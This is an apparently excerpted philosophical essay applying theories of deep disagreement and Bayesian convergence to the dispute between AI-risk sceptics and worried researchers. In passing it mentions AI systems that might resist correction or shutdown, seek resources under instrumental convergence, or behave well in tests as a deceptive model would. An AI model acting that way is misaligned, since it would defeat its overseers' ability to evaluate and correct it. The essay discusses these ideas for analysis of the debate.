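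Ranalli compares the two accounts by how well they fit clear cases of deep disagreement. People in these disagreements think they are giving each other evidence, and they seem to disagree about something true or false. Lynch's account explains this easily, because it holds that people believe their principles and give reasons for them, but the reasons are circular and so don't persuade. The hinge account fits less well. If no reasons bear on a hinge, the creationist and the atheist must both be mistaken in thinking they are offering evidence. On some versions hinges are rules, which are neither true nor false, so it is hard to see how people could disagree about them.

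The hinge account covers a wider range of disagreements, since almost any kind of proposition can be a hinge. Ranalli imagines the philosopher George Berkeley, who believed that only minds and their ideas exist, arguing with a modern materialist. Both think one should settle such questions by careful reasoning and respect for common sense, and each thinks his own view does so. They picture the world very differently even though they share the same principles. Ranalli concludes that neither account is adequate as it stands, and suggests that Lynch's may be a special case of the hinge account. Both are still worth applying to disputes about AI, because the camps might differ in how they reason, in how they picture the world, or in both.

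### What the AI camps might not share

Nobody in the AI dispute cites scripture, and the parties accept experiments, statistics and the fossil record, so anyone who thinks their dispute is deep has to find a less obvious clash. Rosenberg and colleagues identified two good candidates among the sceptics and concerned participants they studied in 2023.

One disagreement is over how much weight to give a long theoretical argument. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help forecast the future. The essay *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates*, which a doctoral researcher based on impressions from the literature, describes a similar division in the wider debate. Many people prefer to forecast from a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. When asked about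 AI, they might give more weight to how often new technologies have caused disasters than to a detailed account of why AI will cause one.

An argument that AI will lead to disaster might have five steps: people build very capable AI, it pursues goals of its own, those goals conflict with ours, it becomes able to overpower us, and nobody stops it in time. If each step has an 80% probability given the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% a step, it is about 3%. A sceptic might dispute these figures, but her deeper objection is that people who construct such sequences overlook the many ways reality can depart from them. A concerned person could reply that there are other routes to disaster.

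Either habit is hard to defend to someone who doesn't have it. The sceptic can list confident theoretical predictions that failed, but the concerned person will ask whether the argument about AI belongs on that list. To answer, the sceptic needs a theoretical argument about which similarities matter and why. The concerned person can point out that physicists reasoned their way to the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had produced one. The sceptic will then ask how many equally clever arguments came to nothing, and answering that requires counting cases.

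Both AI camps use theoretical argument and the history of technology, but they may differ in more than emphasis. On Lynch's account, Cain and Abel's disagreement was deep because they disagreed about which source overrides the other, even though Abel also accepted inference from fossils. The AI camps may disagree in the same way about what to do when a theoretical argument points to catastrophe and the history of technology doesn't.

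The disagreement may also come from the default assumptions people reason from. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached most continents and many of the large mammals there died out. So the sceptics think extinction needs explaining, while the concerned group thinks survival does once AI is much more capable than we are.

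A default assumption matters most when the arguments are inconclusive, as they usually are in this dispute. If neither side can show what goals an advanced AI would have, sceptics conclude that nobody has made the case for alarm, while worried people conclude the same about the case for safety. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, written by someone worried about AI, complains that many machine-learning researchers have no definite belief that things will go well but assume so until they see overwhelming evidence to the contrary. A researcher could fairly answer that the author has a default too.

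The two candidates also support each other, as Fogelin would lead us to expect. Someone who distrusts long arguments has to rely mainly on the past, and in the past humanity has survived every new technology. That record gives her another reason to distrust arguments for sudden catastrophe. Someone who trusts the arguments may conclude that AI is more like a new species than a new technology. In that case the history of technology is a poor guide, and she has to rely on theory even more.

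Neither candidate is a hinge in Pritchard's strict sense. A person can doubt that the world changes slowly and still understand what a reason is, but she could hardly do so while doubting that the world existed yesterday. Lavorerio raises this problem with a dispute among biologists. Michael Behe, who defends intelligent design, argues that some biological systems could not have evolved because removing any part stops them from working. He and his critics apply the same methods to the same laboratory evidence. Lavorerio suspects that he assumes evolution can only add parts one at a time while keeping the same function, but that assumption is too specific to be one of Pritchard's hinges. She still considers the dispute a paradigm of deep disagreement, and faults the theories for not fitting it. If she is right, the AI camps' shared scientific methods don't show that their disagreement is shallow.

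### Worldviews from the inside

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best testimony for this view because they are a party to the dispute they describe. In their account, the parts of a worldview, which may include values, reinforce one another. They report in their AI as Normal Technology guide that many readers find their central thesis, that people can shape AI's effects when they deploy it, almost tautological, but they thought it worth stating because others deny it. They observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

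People see little need to argue for a claim that seems nearly tautological to them, and they suspect that anyone who denies it has misunderstood. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happened when Scott Alexander answered their prediction about forecasting with an argument about human evolution on the savanna. They read his reply several times and still found it hard to tell where they agreed with him. They think a reader who interprets a single statement from one worldview within another will find its author clueless.

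The camps can also disagree about whether an event is evidence. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged, which they thought made no sense. Their forecast of slow effects doesn't depend on capabilities stalling, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against it. This follows from what the thesis says, and other evidence could still count against the thesis, such as how quickly hospitals and companies change. But an opponent may see it as a way of protecting the thesis from the facts.

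In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel of Vox describes reading Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, alongside people who consider AI a normal technology. Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its counterargument. Here she found each side compelling in turn but could hardly entertain both at once, and she compares the two views to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. This is only one reader's experience, but it is what one would expect if each claim drew most of its plausibility from the other claims in the same worldview.

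### Which marks of depth the dispute has

Lavorerio lists the features philosophers most often associate with deep disagreements. They last a long time, spread to connected questions, involve different worldviews, and often become heated. They also offer no clear path to resolution, largely because the parties dispute what would count as evidence. For Fogelin, the parties must also lack common ground where they need it. The AI dispute certainly involves different worldviews, but heat is weak evidence of depth, since Fogelin allows that people can be furious about a shallow disagreement.

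In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well but barely converged, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason the dispute persists. But a disagreement can also persist because nobody yet has the evidence to settle it. Johnson, in *Deep Disagreement, Hinge Commitments, and Intellectual Humility*, imagines two people who disagree about whether global warming will be catastrophic for human life in 30 years or in 75. He thinks neither should be very confident if the available evidence can't settle the question. He reserves the term "deep disagreement" for cases in which the parties feel rational pressure to agree because they think there is a truth they could know.

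Many participants in both groups stressed how little anyone can know about the distant future, which makes their dispute look more like Johnson's climate example, but their forecasts seem too confident for that comparison. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.12% is claiming to know enough to reject 20%, an estimate more than a hundred times higher. The dispute is clearly persistent, which is a mark of deep disagreement, but persistence alone doesn't show that depth is the cause.

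The beliefs involved form something like a system. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. An expert's cluster correlated strongly with their preferred timeline for developing AGI and with how controllable they thought AI systems were. The survey also found that experts tended to be less worried if they had never heard of ideas such as instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and avoiding shutdown. If they are less worried because they haven't met the arguments, their disagreement may be shallow enough to resolve by reading them. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the subject implausible have little reason to learn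 its terms.

Lack of common ground is the mark of deep disagreement that the AI camps fit least well. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. In the survey of experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Defenders of Fogelin can fairly reply that opponents on abortion also agree about much of the biology, and that what matters is whether people agree on the point that decides the question. But Cain and Abel had no comparable agreement about the age of the Earth. The sceptics and the concerned agree on much of the subject in dispute,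 and disagree mainly about how soon and how badly things might go wrong.

The dispute over what counts as evidence is partly deep. The camps give very different weight to theoretical argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people disagree even about things they can already observe, such as how fast AI is spreading. But the sceptics in the study would have raised their estimates if someone had demonstrated dangerous capabilities in a real system, and the concerned accept that kind of evidence too. Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that would detect when agents cross thresholds of ability that could transform a field of work. They said that crossing those thresholds would put much more pressure on their own claims about the barriers to AI's effects, which suggests that they don't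 hold those claims regardless of evidence.

The AI dispute also differs from Fogelin's examples in what it is about. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they differed mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over morality. It covered only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be why they hold their views. Still, no future discovery about a fetus's heartbeat would tell the two sides in Fogelin's abortion example whether the fetus is a person, whereas by 2100 AI will either have caused an existential catastrophe or not. That fact would settle the question about this century, but too late for anyone deciding what to do now. Until then people have to rely on weaker signs, and their defaults can still affect how they read those signs.

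## The case that reasons can still settle them

Someone who discovers that her reading of the evidence depends on a default she can't defend might stop relying on that reading. In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), Feldman bases a reply to Fogelin on much the same idea. If one person believes a claim and another denies it, they can resolve the disagreement by both suspending judgement. Feldman thinks they often should, even when the claim belongs to someone's framework.

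### Suspending judgement

In Feldman's example, two people disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955. The first finds his answer in a trusted encyclopedia, and the second finds an equally good encyclopedia that names the other team. Until they have reason to think one of the books is wrong, both should suspend judgement. It makes no difference which book either read first or how much he has bet.

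Feldman thinks the question of whether groups can have moral claims, which Fogelin saw no way to decide, can also be resolved rationally. If the available reasons favour one answer, both parties should accept it, and if they don't, both should suspend judgement, though the parties may be too stubborn to do so.

A defender of Fogelin could say that people with different frameworks may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Feldman answers that they can argue about what the evidence supports, and suspend judgement about that too if neither view is better supported. And if someone grants that her opponent's conclusion is as reasonable as her own, it is unclear what she still objects to. If framework propositions instead cannot be rationally assessed at all, she has no grounds for preferring hers to anyone else's, and again she should suspend judgement.

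This uses the pessimist's own premise against him, but it works badly for the most basic certainties. A person who suspended judgement about whether her memory was ever reliable could hardly follow the reasoning that led her to do so. It works better for a default such as "the world usually changes slowly", because she can set that aside and still reason.

In *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, Henderson (2020) objects that Feldman has changed what "resolution" means. She draws on the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguished the agreement people start an inquiry with from the agreement they reach by inquiring. Suppose Ann is certain that a claim is true and Bob is certain that it is false. To investigate it together, they both first suspend judgement. In Feldman's sense, they have then resolved their disagreement before either has offered an argument. They might go on to argue for years and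 learn nothing more about the claim, and Feldman would still have to call the disagreement resolved.

Henderson therefore looks at how much the parties jointly accept. After Ann and Bob have withdrawn, all they share about the claim is that it is either true or false, which is uninformative. An argument is productive, in her sense, if it adds something relevant to what they share. She thinks Fogelin was asking whether argument can do this for people who begin with very little in common, and Feldman doesn't show that it can. Feldman acknowledges that people who suspend judgement have left the issue open, but replies that they have made some progress because they have learned that their earlier views depended on a principle they could not support. That is a real gain, but it doesn't settle what a government should do.

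Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, finds Feldman's solution least plausible for the dispute between a creationist and a scientist over the age of the Earth, where it would not seem rational for both to suspend judgement. Feldman can answer that he recommends suspending judgement only when the evidence is balanced, and here it isn't, so both should accept the scientist's view. But then a resolution is "available" only in the sense that the creationist ought to accept evidence she rejects, which leaves open Fogelin's question of how anyone could give her a reason to accept it.

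In the AI dispute, suspending judgement could mean treating every probability between the two groups' medians in the 2023 study, 0.12% and 20%, as open. That range is more than Ann and Bob had, since it rules out both complete safety and near-certain doom. But it would support only cheap precautions, which the two sides could agree on without suspending judgement.

People might also move closer simply because they notice that they disagree. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. On conciliatory views, someone who finds that a peer disagrees with her should become less confident. The best known is the Equal Weight View, on which she gives the peer's opinion as much weight as her own. Matheson argues in *Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution* (2021) that this view makes even deep disagreements between peers rationally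 resolvable. On steadfast views she may keep her belief, for example because she judged the evidence correctly and her peer did not. Feldman counts a peer's dissent as evidence against the belief, but allows that the original evidence may outweigh it. Conciliation seems right when two people add up the same figures and get different totals. It is harder to apply to forecasters and AI specialists, who are peers only if their different skills matter equally for this question, and they may well disagree about that too. Each side probably has some reason to be less confident. But a sceptic who raised her estimate of the risk only because capable people disagreed with her would have learned nothing new about how AI might cause a disaster, so Henderson's complaint applies to this kind of agreement as well.

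### Arguing about the framework

People often seem to argue rationally about hinge commitments, which would be odd if nobody could. The existence of physical objects is a standard example of a hinge, yet Berkeley argued against it. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, quotes the philosopher Harvey Siegel's remark that teachers might well set students an essay on whether Berkeley's arguments succeed. Arroyo doesn't think this settles the matter, since people can be wrong in believing that they are arguing rationally. A student can write an excellent essay on Berkeley without giving anyone a reason to doubt that tables exist. But to answer Siegel, the pessimist still has to go through the arguments on each side and show that none has any real force, and readers may disagree.

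The pessimist could try to avoid that work by insisting that evidence must always be more certain than what it supports. Arroyo notes that several critics reject this principle, and ordinary cases seem to support the critics. If five strangers separately report that a bridge is closed, a driver can be more certain that it is closed than that any one of them is honest.

In *Deep Disagreements*, Aikin and Talisse doubt that any real dispute entirely lacks shared ground. If one person says that birds fly and another says that they don't, but they mean different things by "bird" and "fly" and would consult different authorities about both, they have misunderstood each other and are not really disagreeing. So people who do disagree must already share a good deal. Aikin and Talisse test this on the "neo-reactionary" right, whose writers consider liberal democracy obviously misguided and think that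 universities and the press keep everyone else under an illusion. Even to say this, the writers have to distinguish appearance from reality and assume that it is better to know the truth than to be fooled, and their opponents accept both the distinction and the assumption.

However, people can have enough common ground to contradict each other but not enough to settle who is right. A creationist and a geologist, for example, mean much the same thing by "the Earth is 7,000 years old". Aikin and Talisse admit that argument may never resolve some disagreements, and claim only that it remains possible and worthwhile. They also warn that someone who mistakes a difficult disagreement for a hopeless one loses the chance to reason with a person who could have been persuaded. That is a good reason to keep talking, as long as it doesn't delay an urgent decision.

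Aikin and Talisse also argue that someone who explains her opponents' resistance by calling them deluded invites them to say the same about her, and then neither side gains an advantage. In the AI dispute, a worried researcher may suspect that sceptics can't bear to think about extinction, while a sceptic may suspect that worried researchers have talked one another into their fears. Either could be right about some people, but neither suspicion is evidence about what AI will do.

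Whether hinges prevent a rational resolution also depends on what hinges are. Ranalli argues that pessimism follows if reasons can't bear on them at all, but that it need not follow on Crispin Wright's account. Wright thinks people can be *entitled* to trust certain things without evidence. A scientist reading a thermometer may trust her eyes without first testing them, because she has no particular reason to doubt them and any test would rely on something no more secure. She can lose this entitlement, for instance by learning she has taken a drug that causes hallucinations. Two people whose hinges clash can therefore discuss whether one of them has lost the entitlement to hers. Similarly, a forecaster may be entitled to presume that the world changes slowly until she has good reason to think this case is different. The two AI camps can discuss whether the recent pace of AI progress is such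 a reason.

The entitlement account allows a resolution but doesn't guarantee one, because both people may keep their entitlements. It also needs a rule for which commitments qualify. Arroyo warns that without one, someone could claim that the moral acceptability of slavery was a hinge. Pritchard's more indirect route, on which a hinge shifts after enough of a person's ordinary beliefs have changed, may not work in every case either. Gariazzo, in *Against Pritchard's refutation of epistemic relativism*, objects that Pritchard's examples are resolvable because of special features that not every deep disagreement shares.

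### A different question

Melchior thinks philosophers should stop using the concept of deep disagreement. They can test a theory of knowledge against people's everyday judgements about who knows what, but nobody had an everyday concept of deep disagreement before Fogelin introduced the term. Philosophers also disagree about the clearest examples. Fogelin chose abortion and affirmative action, while many now prefer the dispute between the creationist and the scientist. So nothing can show that the hinge account is correct and Lynch's account in terms of principles is wrong. There may be disagreements of both kinds. Melchior would rather ask which disagreements people can't rationally resolve, and why.

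Melchior (2023) argues in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement* that if there were no good way to find out whether a claim was true, two perfectly rational people would recognise this, suspend judgement, and so no longer disagree. The interesting cases involve honest people who faithfully follow their own standards, which may be mistaken. They can't rationally resolve their disagreement unless an available method that both consider proper would bring them to the same view.

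Melchior shows that a single shared method can be enough to settle a dispute. Suppose the creationist accepts one geological technique that can override scripture, or she and the scientist agree to trust a religious leader who is also a trained geologist. They can then settle the age of the Earth, and their disagreement no longer looks deep, although the rest of their worldviews may differ as much as before. Without such a method, they can dispute each new piece of evidence in the same way as the last. They can look for further evidence that a source is reliable, but that helps only if they eventually reach something they both accept. Melchior also distinguishes disputes that no possible method could settle from those that could be settled by an experiment nobody can perform yet.

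Melchior concedes that his case for replacing the old notion is not conclusive. One could object that it doesn't explain why some people have no method in common, as hinges and fundamental principles were supposed to do. He also holds each person's standards fixed when he asks whether a disagreement is resolvable. Andrew Lugg, an early critic of Fogelin whom Henderson quotes, thought that people could shift ground during an argument as they found faults in their own views and unexpected strengths in their opponents'. If they can also change their standards for good reasons, a disagreement that is irresolvable today may become resolvable. Still, Melchior's question is easier to apply to AI than Fogelin's, because we can ask whether a worldview's holders and their opponents would trust the same test without first deciding whether the worldview is deep.

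### What the AI camps share

The AI camps can argue from more shared premises than the creationist and the scientist can. Both accept arithmetic and the rules of probability, and both think a forecaster's track record is evidence of her skill. They even agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they start from different defaults, so sceptics apply this rule to predictions of extinction and worried people apply it to promises of safety.

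Cardinal Bellarmine's dispute with Galileo about the heavens raises a similar puzzle, because Bellarmine relied on scripture. Richard Rorty thought that the two sides had clashing systems of belief. In a passage that Arroyo quotes, Paul Boghossian replies that Bellarmine may have followed the same norms of reasoning as everyone else and used them to reach a surprising theory, that a certain old book is the revealed word of God. If so, one can ask for evidence of that theory as one would for any other. Likewise, the AI camps could share standards of reasoning and differ only in their theories about whether AI is more like a new technology or a new species.

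Arroyo points out that philosophers still need criteria for telling when two people share a system of beliefs, and without them it is hard to say whether Boghossian is right. A theory that scripture outweighs any telescope observation functions much like a basic principle. The comparison of AI to a new species is less like a basic principle, because it consists of smaller claims that people can investigate separately. Humans were dangerous to other animals partly because they pursued their own ends and the animals could not stop them. Researchers can ask whether AI systems pursue ends that their developers did not intend, and whether they resist correction. Sceptics and people worried about AI may expect different answers, but they would accept many of the same experiments.

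Both sides accept the rule about extraordinary claims, but that is not enough common ground. To apply the rule, people must judge how improbable a claim is before considering the evidence for it, and the two sides disagree about that. They can still give each other reasons for those judgements, which is more than one would expect from Fogelin's account. But they may lack a way to use their common ground. Henderson observes that people can have common ground and still find it hard to identify, because not all their commitments are clear even to themselves.

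The hardest case is the difference in how far the camps trust long theoretical arguments. The effect of that difference depends on what else they disagree about, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose history alone suggests a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, while theoretical argument suggests 50%. A person who gives a 40% chance that theory is the better guide here would arrive at

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0.1% ≈ 20%

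which is the median estimate of the concerned group. To arrive at the sceptics' median of 0.12% in the same way, she would have to give theory a chance of only 0.04%, or one in 2,500. That looks like a refusal on principle to let theory count.

But a sceptic can reach the same estimate by another route. She may also dispute the premises of the argument, and think that good theoretical reasoning supports a chance of only 1%. Then she can give theory a 2% chance of being the better guide, because

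0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.12%

Her trust in theory is now a twentieth of the worried person's, instead of a thousandth. The rest of the gap comes from an ordinary disagreement about what the theory implies. We can't tell from the two overall forecasts which of these sceptics she is, so we would have to ask her.

A difference in degree of trust becomes a difference in principle when no amount of evidence could change it. Abel would not change his mind however many fossils Cain found. A sceptic who gives theory a 2% chance can say what would raise that to 10%, such as theorists making a series of surprising predictions that came true. The worried person should be able to say how many failed predictions would bring his 40% down. If both can answer, they differ in degree. If either says that nothing would change their estimate, the pessimists are right about that person at least.

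Even a difference in degree can be too large to overcome in practice. If a sceptic would need thirty years of successful predictions before she trusted the theory, and her opponent thinks dangerous AI may arrive in five years, they are like Melchior's disputants whose decisive experiment nobody can yet perform. They would also have to agree in advance on which predictions to count, since each would be tempted to leave out the unfavourable ones afterwards.

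## How shared evidence can fail to bring two people together

Two people who agree beforehand on which results to count may still draw different conclusions from them. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how this can happen without either of them making a mistake.

### Starting points and readings of evidence

Suppose Ann gives a 90% probability to the claim that AI will far exceed the best humans at most cognitive work by 2040, and Ben gives it 5%. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Ann's odds are 90/10, or 9, and Ben's are 5/95, or 1/19. When evidence arrives, each of them should calculate

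new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the evidence fits the claim than its denial.

An AI system passes a difficult new test, and both think this result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann's odds rise to 36, a probability of 97.3%, and Ben's rise to 4/19, or 17.4%. After five independent results of that strength, both have multiplied their original odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, which puts Ann at 99.99% and Ben at 98.2%. Ben now also thinks the claim is very likely true, though he never accepted Ann's reasons for starting at 90%.

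But suppose Ben doubts that such tests measure real ability. He thinks the systems were equally likely to pass whether or not the claim is true, so his likelihood ratio is 1. Ann still goes to 99.99%, but Ben stays at 5%, so the gap between them grows from 85 percentage points to 95. With enough evidence, people who start with different views will come to agree if they read it in the same way, but if they read it differently, more evidence doesn't remove that difference and can widen the gap.

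Even the first kind of convergence is incomplete, because the shared evidence leaves the ratio between two people's odds unchanged. Ann's odds were 171 times Ben's at the start, and they still are after five shared results. Their probabilities look close only because neither can exceed 100%. Likewise, if the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study received reassuring evidence and interpreted it the same way, both groups' estimates of catastrophe would fall towards zero, but the concerned group's odds would remain about 200 times the sceptics'. The practical dispute might end anyway if both estimates became too small to justify costly precautions.

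### What the convergence theorem requires

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when opinions merge. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, set out its conditions. Two people revise their opinions by Bayes' rule and see the same growing body of evidence, which eventually settles every question they have opinions about. They must also, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, "agree on what events are possible", so that neither gives zero probability to something the other takes seriously. Each of them is then certain that their opinions will merge. If P and Q are their probabilities after n observations, the largest difference between them over all events A shrinks to nothing:

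max |Pₙ(A) − Qₙ(A)| → 0 as n grows

The AI camps come close to meeting some of these conditions. They can read the same published evidence, though people inside AI companies see more. Most forecasters also agree about what is possible, since even the median sceptic gave catastrophe a probability above zero. Someone who holds that no machine could in principle match a human mind is an exception, because she gives that outcome odds of zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio leaves them unchanged.

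Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when two people agree only partly about what is possible but agree about which observations they might make. Suppose Ann puts 70% of her probability on possibilities that Ben also allows, and 30% on possibilities he rules out. If the other conditions hold, then to be coherent she must expect a 70% chance that their opinions will merge and a 30% chance that they will end up disagreeing as much as two people can, with no chance of an outcome in between.

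The theorem requires that the evidence eventually settle every question, and this is the condition that AI disputes most clearly fail. AI systems could keep passing tests forever without the results settling what the tests measure. Ann and Ben's question will be settled in 2040, but the theorem doesn't establish how close their opinions will be before then. It also describes only what each person must expect given her own probabilities, so it guarantees nothing if the truth is among the possibilities to which she gave zero probability.

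### Learning from each other's opinions

People can also learn from the mere fact that another person disagrees. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same *priors*, the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence. Their present opinions are also common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Aumann proved that their opinions must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

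In Aumann's example, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they learn less from the numbers. But they learn a little more from each revised estimate, and the theorem implies that they will keep revising until they agree.

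If Ann and Ben were like these two people, she would infer from his 5% that he had seen something discouraging, and he would infer from her 90% that she had seen something encouraging. They could not discuss the matter honestly and remain so far apart. The participants in the 2023 study did remain far apart, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must have failed. It was most likely the assumption of common priors, because the two groups reasoned from different defaults.

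Aumann admitted that people who respect each other often disagree heartily, which might count against common priors. But he noted that they may instead suspect each other of systematic biases. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, makes this kind of explanation precise. Besides common priors, Aumann's proof requires, among other things, common knowledge that both people have that prior and that both revise it by Bayes' rule. If either assumption is weakened, two people can have the same prior, revise it correctly and still knowingly disagree. A sceptic who suspects that worried researchers have been carried away by a good story doesn't take it for granted that they revise correctly. So the failure to converge in 2023 doesn't prove that the groups had different priors, or that anyone was irrational.

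### When the same evidence drives people apart

Ben's view stayed the same while Ann's changed, but the same evidence sometimes moves two people in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this can be rational, though psychologists have often treated it as a sign of irrationality. They imagine two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning, but one believes Smith is playing white and the other believes Jones is, so the first becomes more confident that Smith is the better player and the second that Jones is.

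Two people move away from each other like this exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the one who already thought the claim less likely and above 1 for the other. Jern and colleagues asked when this can happen to people who agree about how the factors involved are connected and differ only in their starting beliefs. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, they must move in the same direction. If it also depends on another factor, such as who is playing white, they may move apart because they have different beliefs about that factor.

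The third factor can be a worldview. In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that operators had safely contained, and both groups became more certain of their views. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns even in a safe plant and so found the containment reassuring, while the opponents may have thought a safe plant would not break down at all. They claim only that the experiment can't rule out this reasoning, not that the participants used it. AI incidents can divide people in the same way. When a company catches a model misbehaving in a test, one person may take this as evidence that the safety procedure works, while another focuses on the misbehavior.

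Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by giving 417 people an invented medical case. A patient had one of four diseases, which belonged to two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Two test results then contradicted each other. In one version, one result identified the most common disease in the likelier class, and the other identified the rarest disease in the other class. A good reasoner would suspect that the result identifying the rarest disease was wrong and become more confident in the likelier class. When the experimenters also asked which result was more likely to be accurate, 43% of people became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group whose results identified only the two classes. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident.

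Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people, then ran a version with new stories and 1,206 people (*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*). Again, more people became confident when the theory predicted they would. But on average they gained no more confidence than the control group, so they polarised less than ideal reasoners would have. The experiments make it plausible that people can polarise rationally, but they are weak evidence that rational polarisation explains any particular dispute.

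Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's opinions often move in directions they could have predicted, which standard Bayesian theory can't justify. Suppose someone knows that a year among people who worry about AI would make her more worried. If she expects to respond correctly to what she learns there, she should already be more worried now. For the same reason, nobody can expect a crux to move their estimate in only one direction. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarisation can still be rational, but the argument requires giving up standard Bayesian assumptions.

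### How doubts about a test protect a belief

Ben distrusted the tests completely, which is unusual. Suppose instead that he thinks there is a 10% chance that they are valid, meaning that they measure real ability. If they are valid, he thinks a system has an 80% chance of passing when the claim about 2040 is true and a 20% chance when it is false. If they aren't valid, he thinks it has an 80% chance of passing whether or not the claim is true.

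When a system passes, Ben's probability for the claim rises only from 5% to 5.4%, while his probability that the tests are valid falls from 10% to about 3%. He thinks the claim is probably false, so a pass would surprise him if the tests were valid, and he finds it easier to believe that they are flawed. If Ann had also started with a 10% probability that the tests were valid, hers would fall only to 9.3%, because she expected a pass. Ben's belief about AI makes him trust the tests less, so the result does little to change that belief.

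More results of the same kind hardly help. After n passes, Ben's likelihood ratio is

0.8ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ)

which never exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11. However many tests the systems pass, he will never go above 5.5%, because his doubt applies to all the tests at once. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied this problem in general. Earlier convergence results assumed that people know how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about this can leave people far apart after infinitely many observations.

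Evidence about the tests themselves would change Ben's view more. If a convincing comparison of test scores with performance in ordinary jobs first raised his trust in the tests to 90%, five passes would raise his estimate from 5% to 34%.

It is often reasonable to protect a belief in this way, because every test of a claim relies on further assumptions that might be wrong. Jern and colleagues note that even the psychologists who ran the best-known polarisation experiment saw nothing wrong with being more suspicious of a study that reports a herbal cure for cancer. Ben is in a good position if he also has reasons, independent of his view of AI, to distrust the tests. He could point to Epic's sepsis tool, which did much worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests.

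His doubt stops being legitimate if he applies it only to results he dislikes. If he thinks passing a test is no evidence of ability, he can't cite failing it as evidence of AI's limits. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of starting beliefs can make that rational. The same applies to people who worry about AI. They can reasonably say that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, since a deceptive model would behave well too. But if they would count bad behaviour as evidence of danger, they must count good behaviour as at least slight evidence of safety.

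Ben also has to account for the 3% chance that the tests were valid. Someone who decides that a result is probably worthless and then ignores it entirely will end up more confident than the evidence justifies.

### Whether one number is enough

So far Ann and Ben have each assigned the claim a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability misrepresents a subject people know little about.

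Lohn imagines a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence in favour of rolling a star supports a probability of only 1/6, because you know of only one star on six sides, though you might say 1/3 based on the three sides you have seen. Lohn calls the 1/6 *Belief*. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star, which is whatever the evidence against leaves open, is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

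An expert's view then consists of three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N). Ben's 5% could stand for [0.05, 0.95, 0] if he has all the information he needs, which gives the claim a Plausibility of 5%. It could also stand for [0.001, 0.019, 0.98] if he knows almost nothing, which gives it a Plausibility of 98%.

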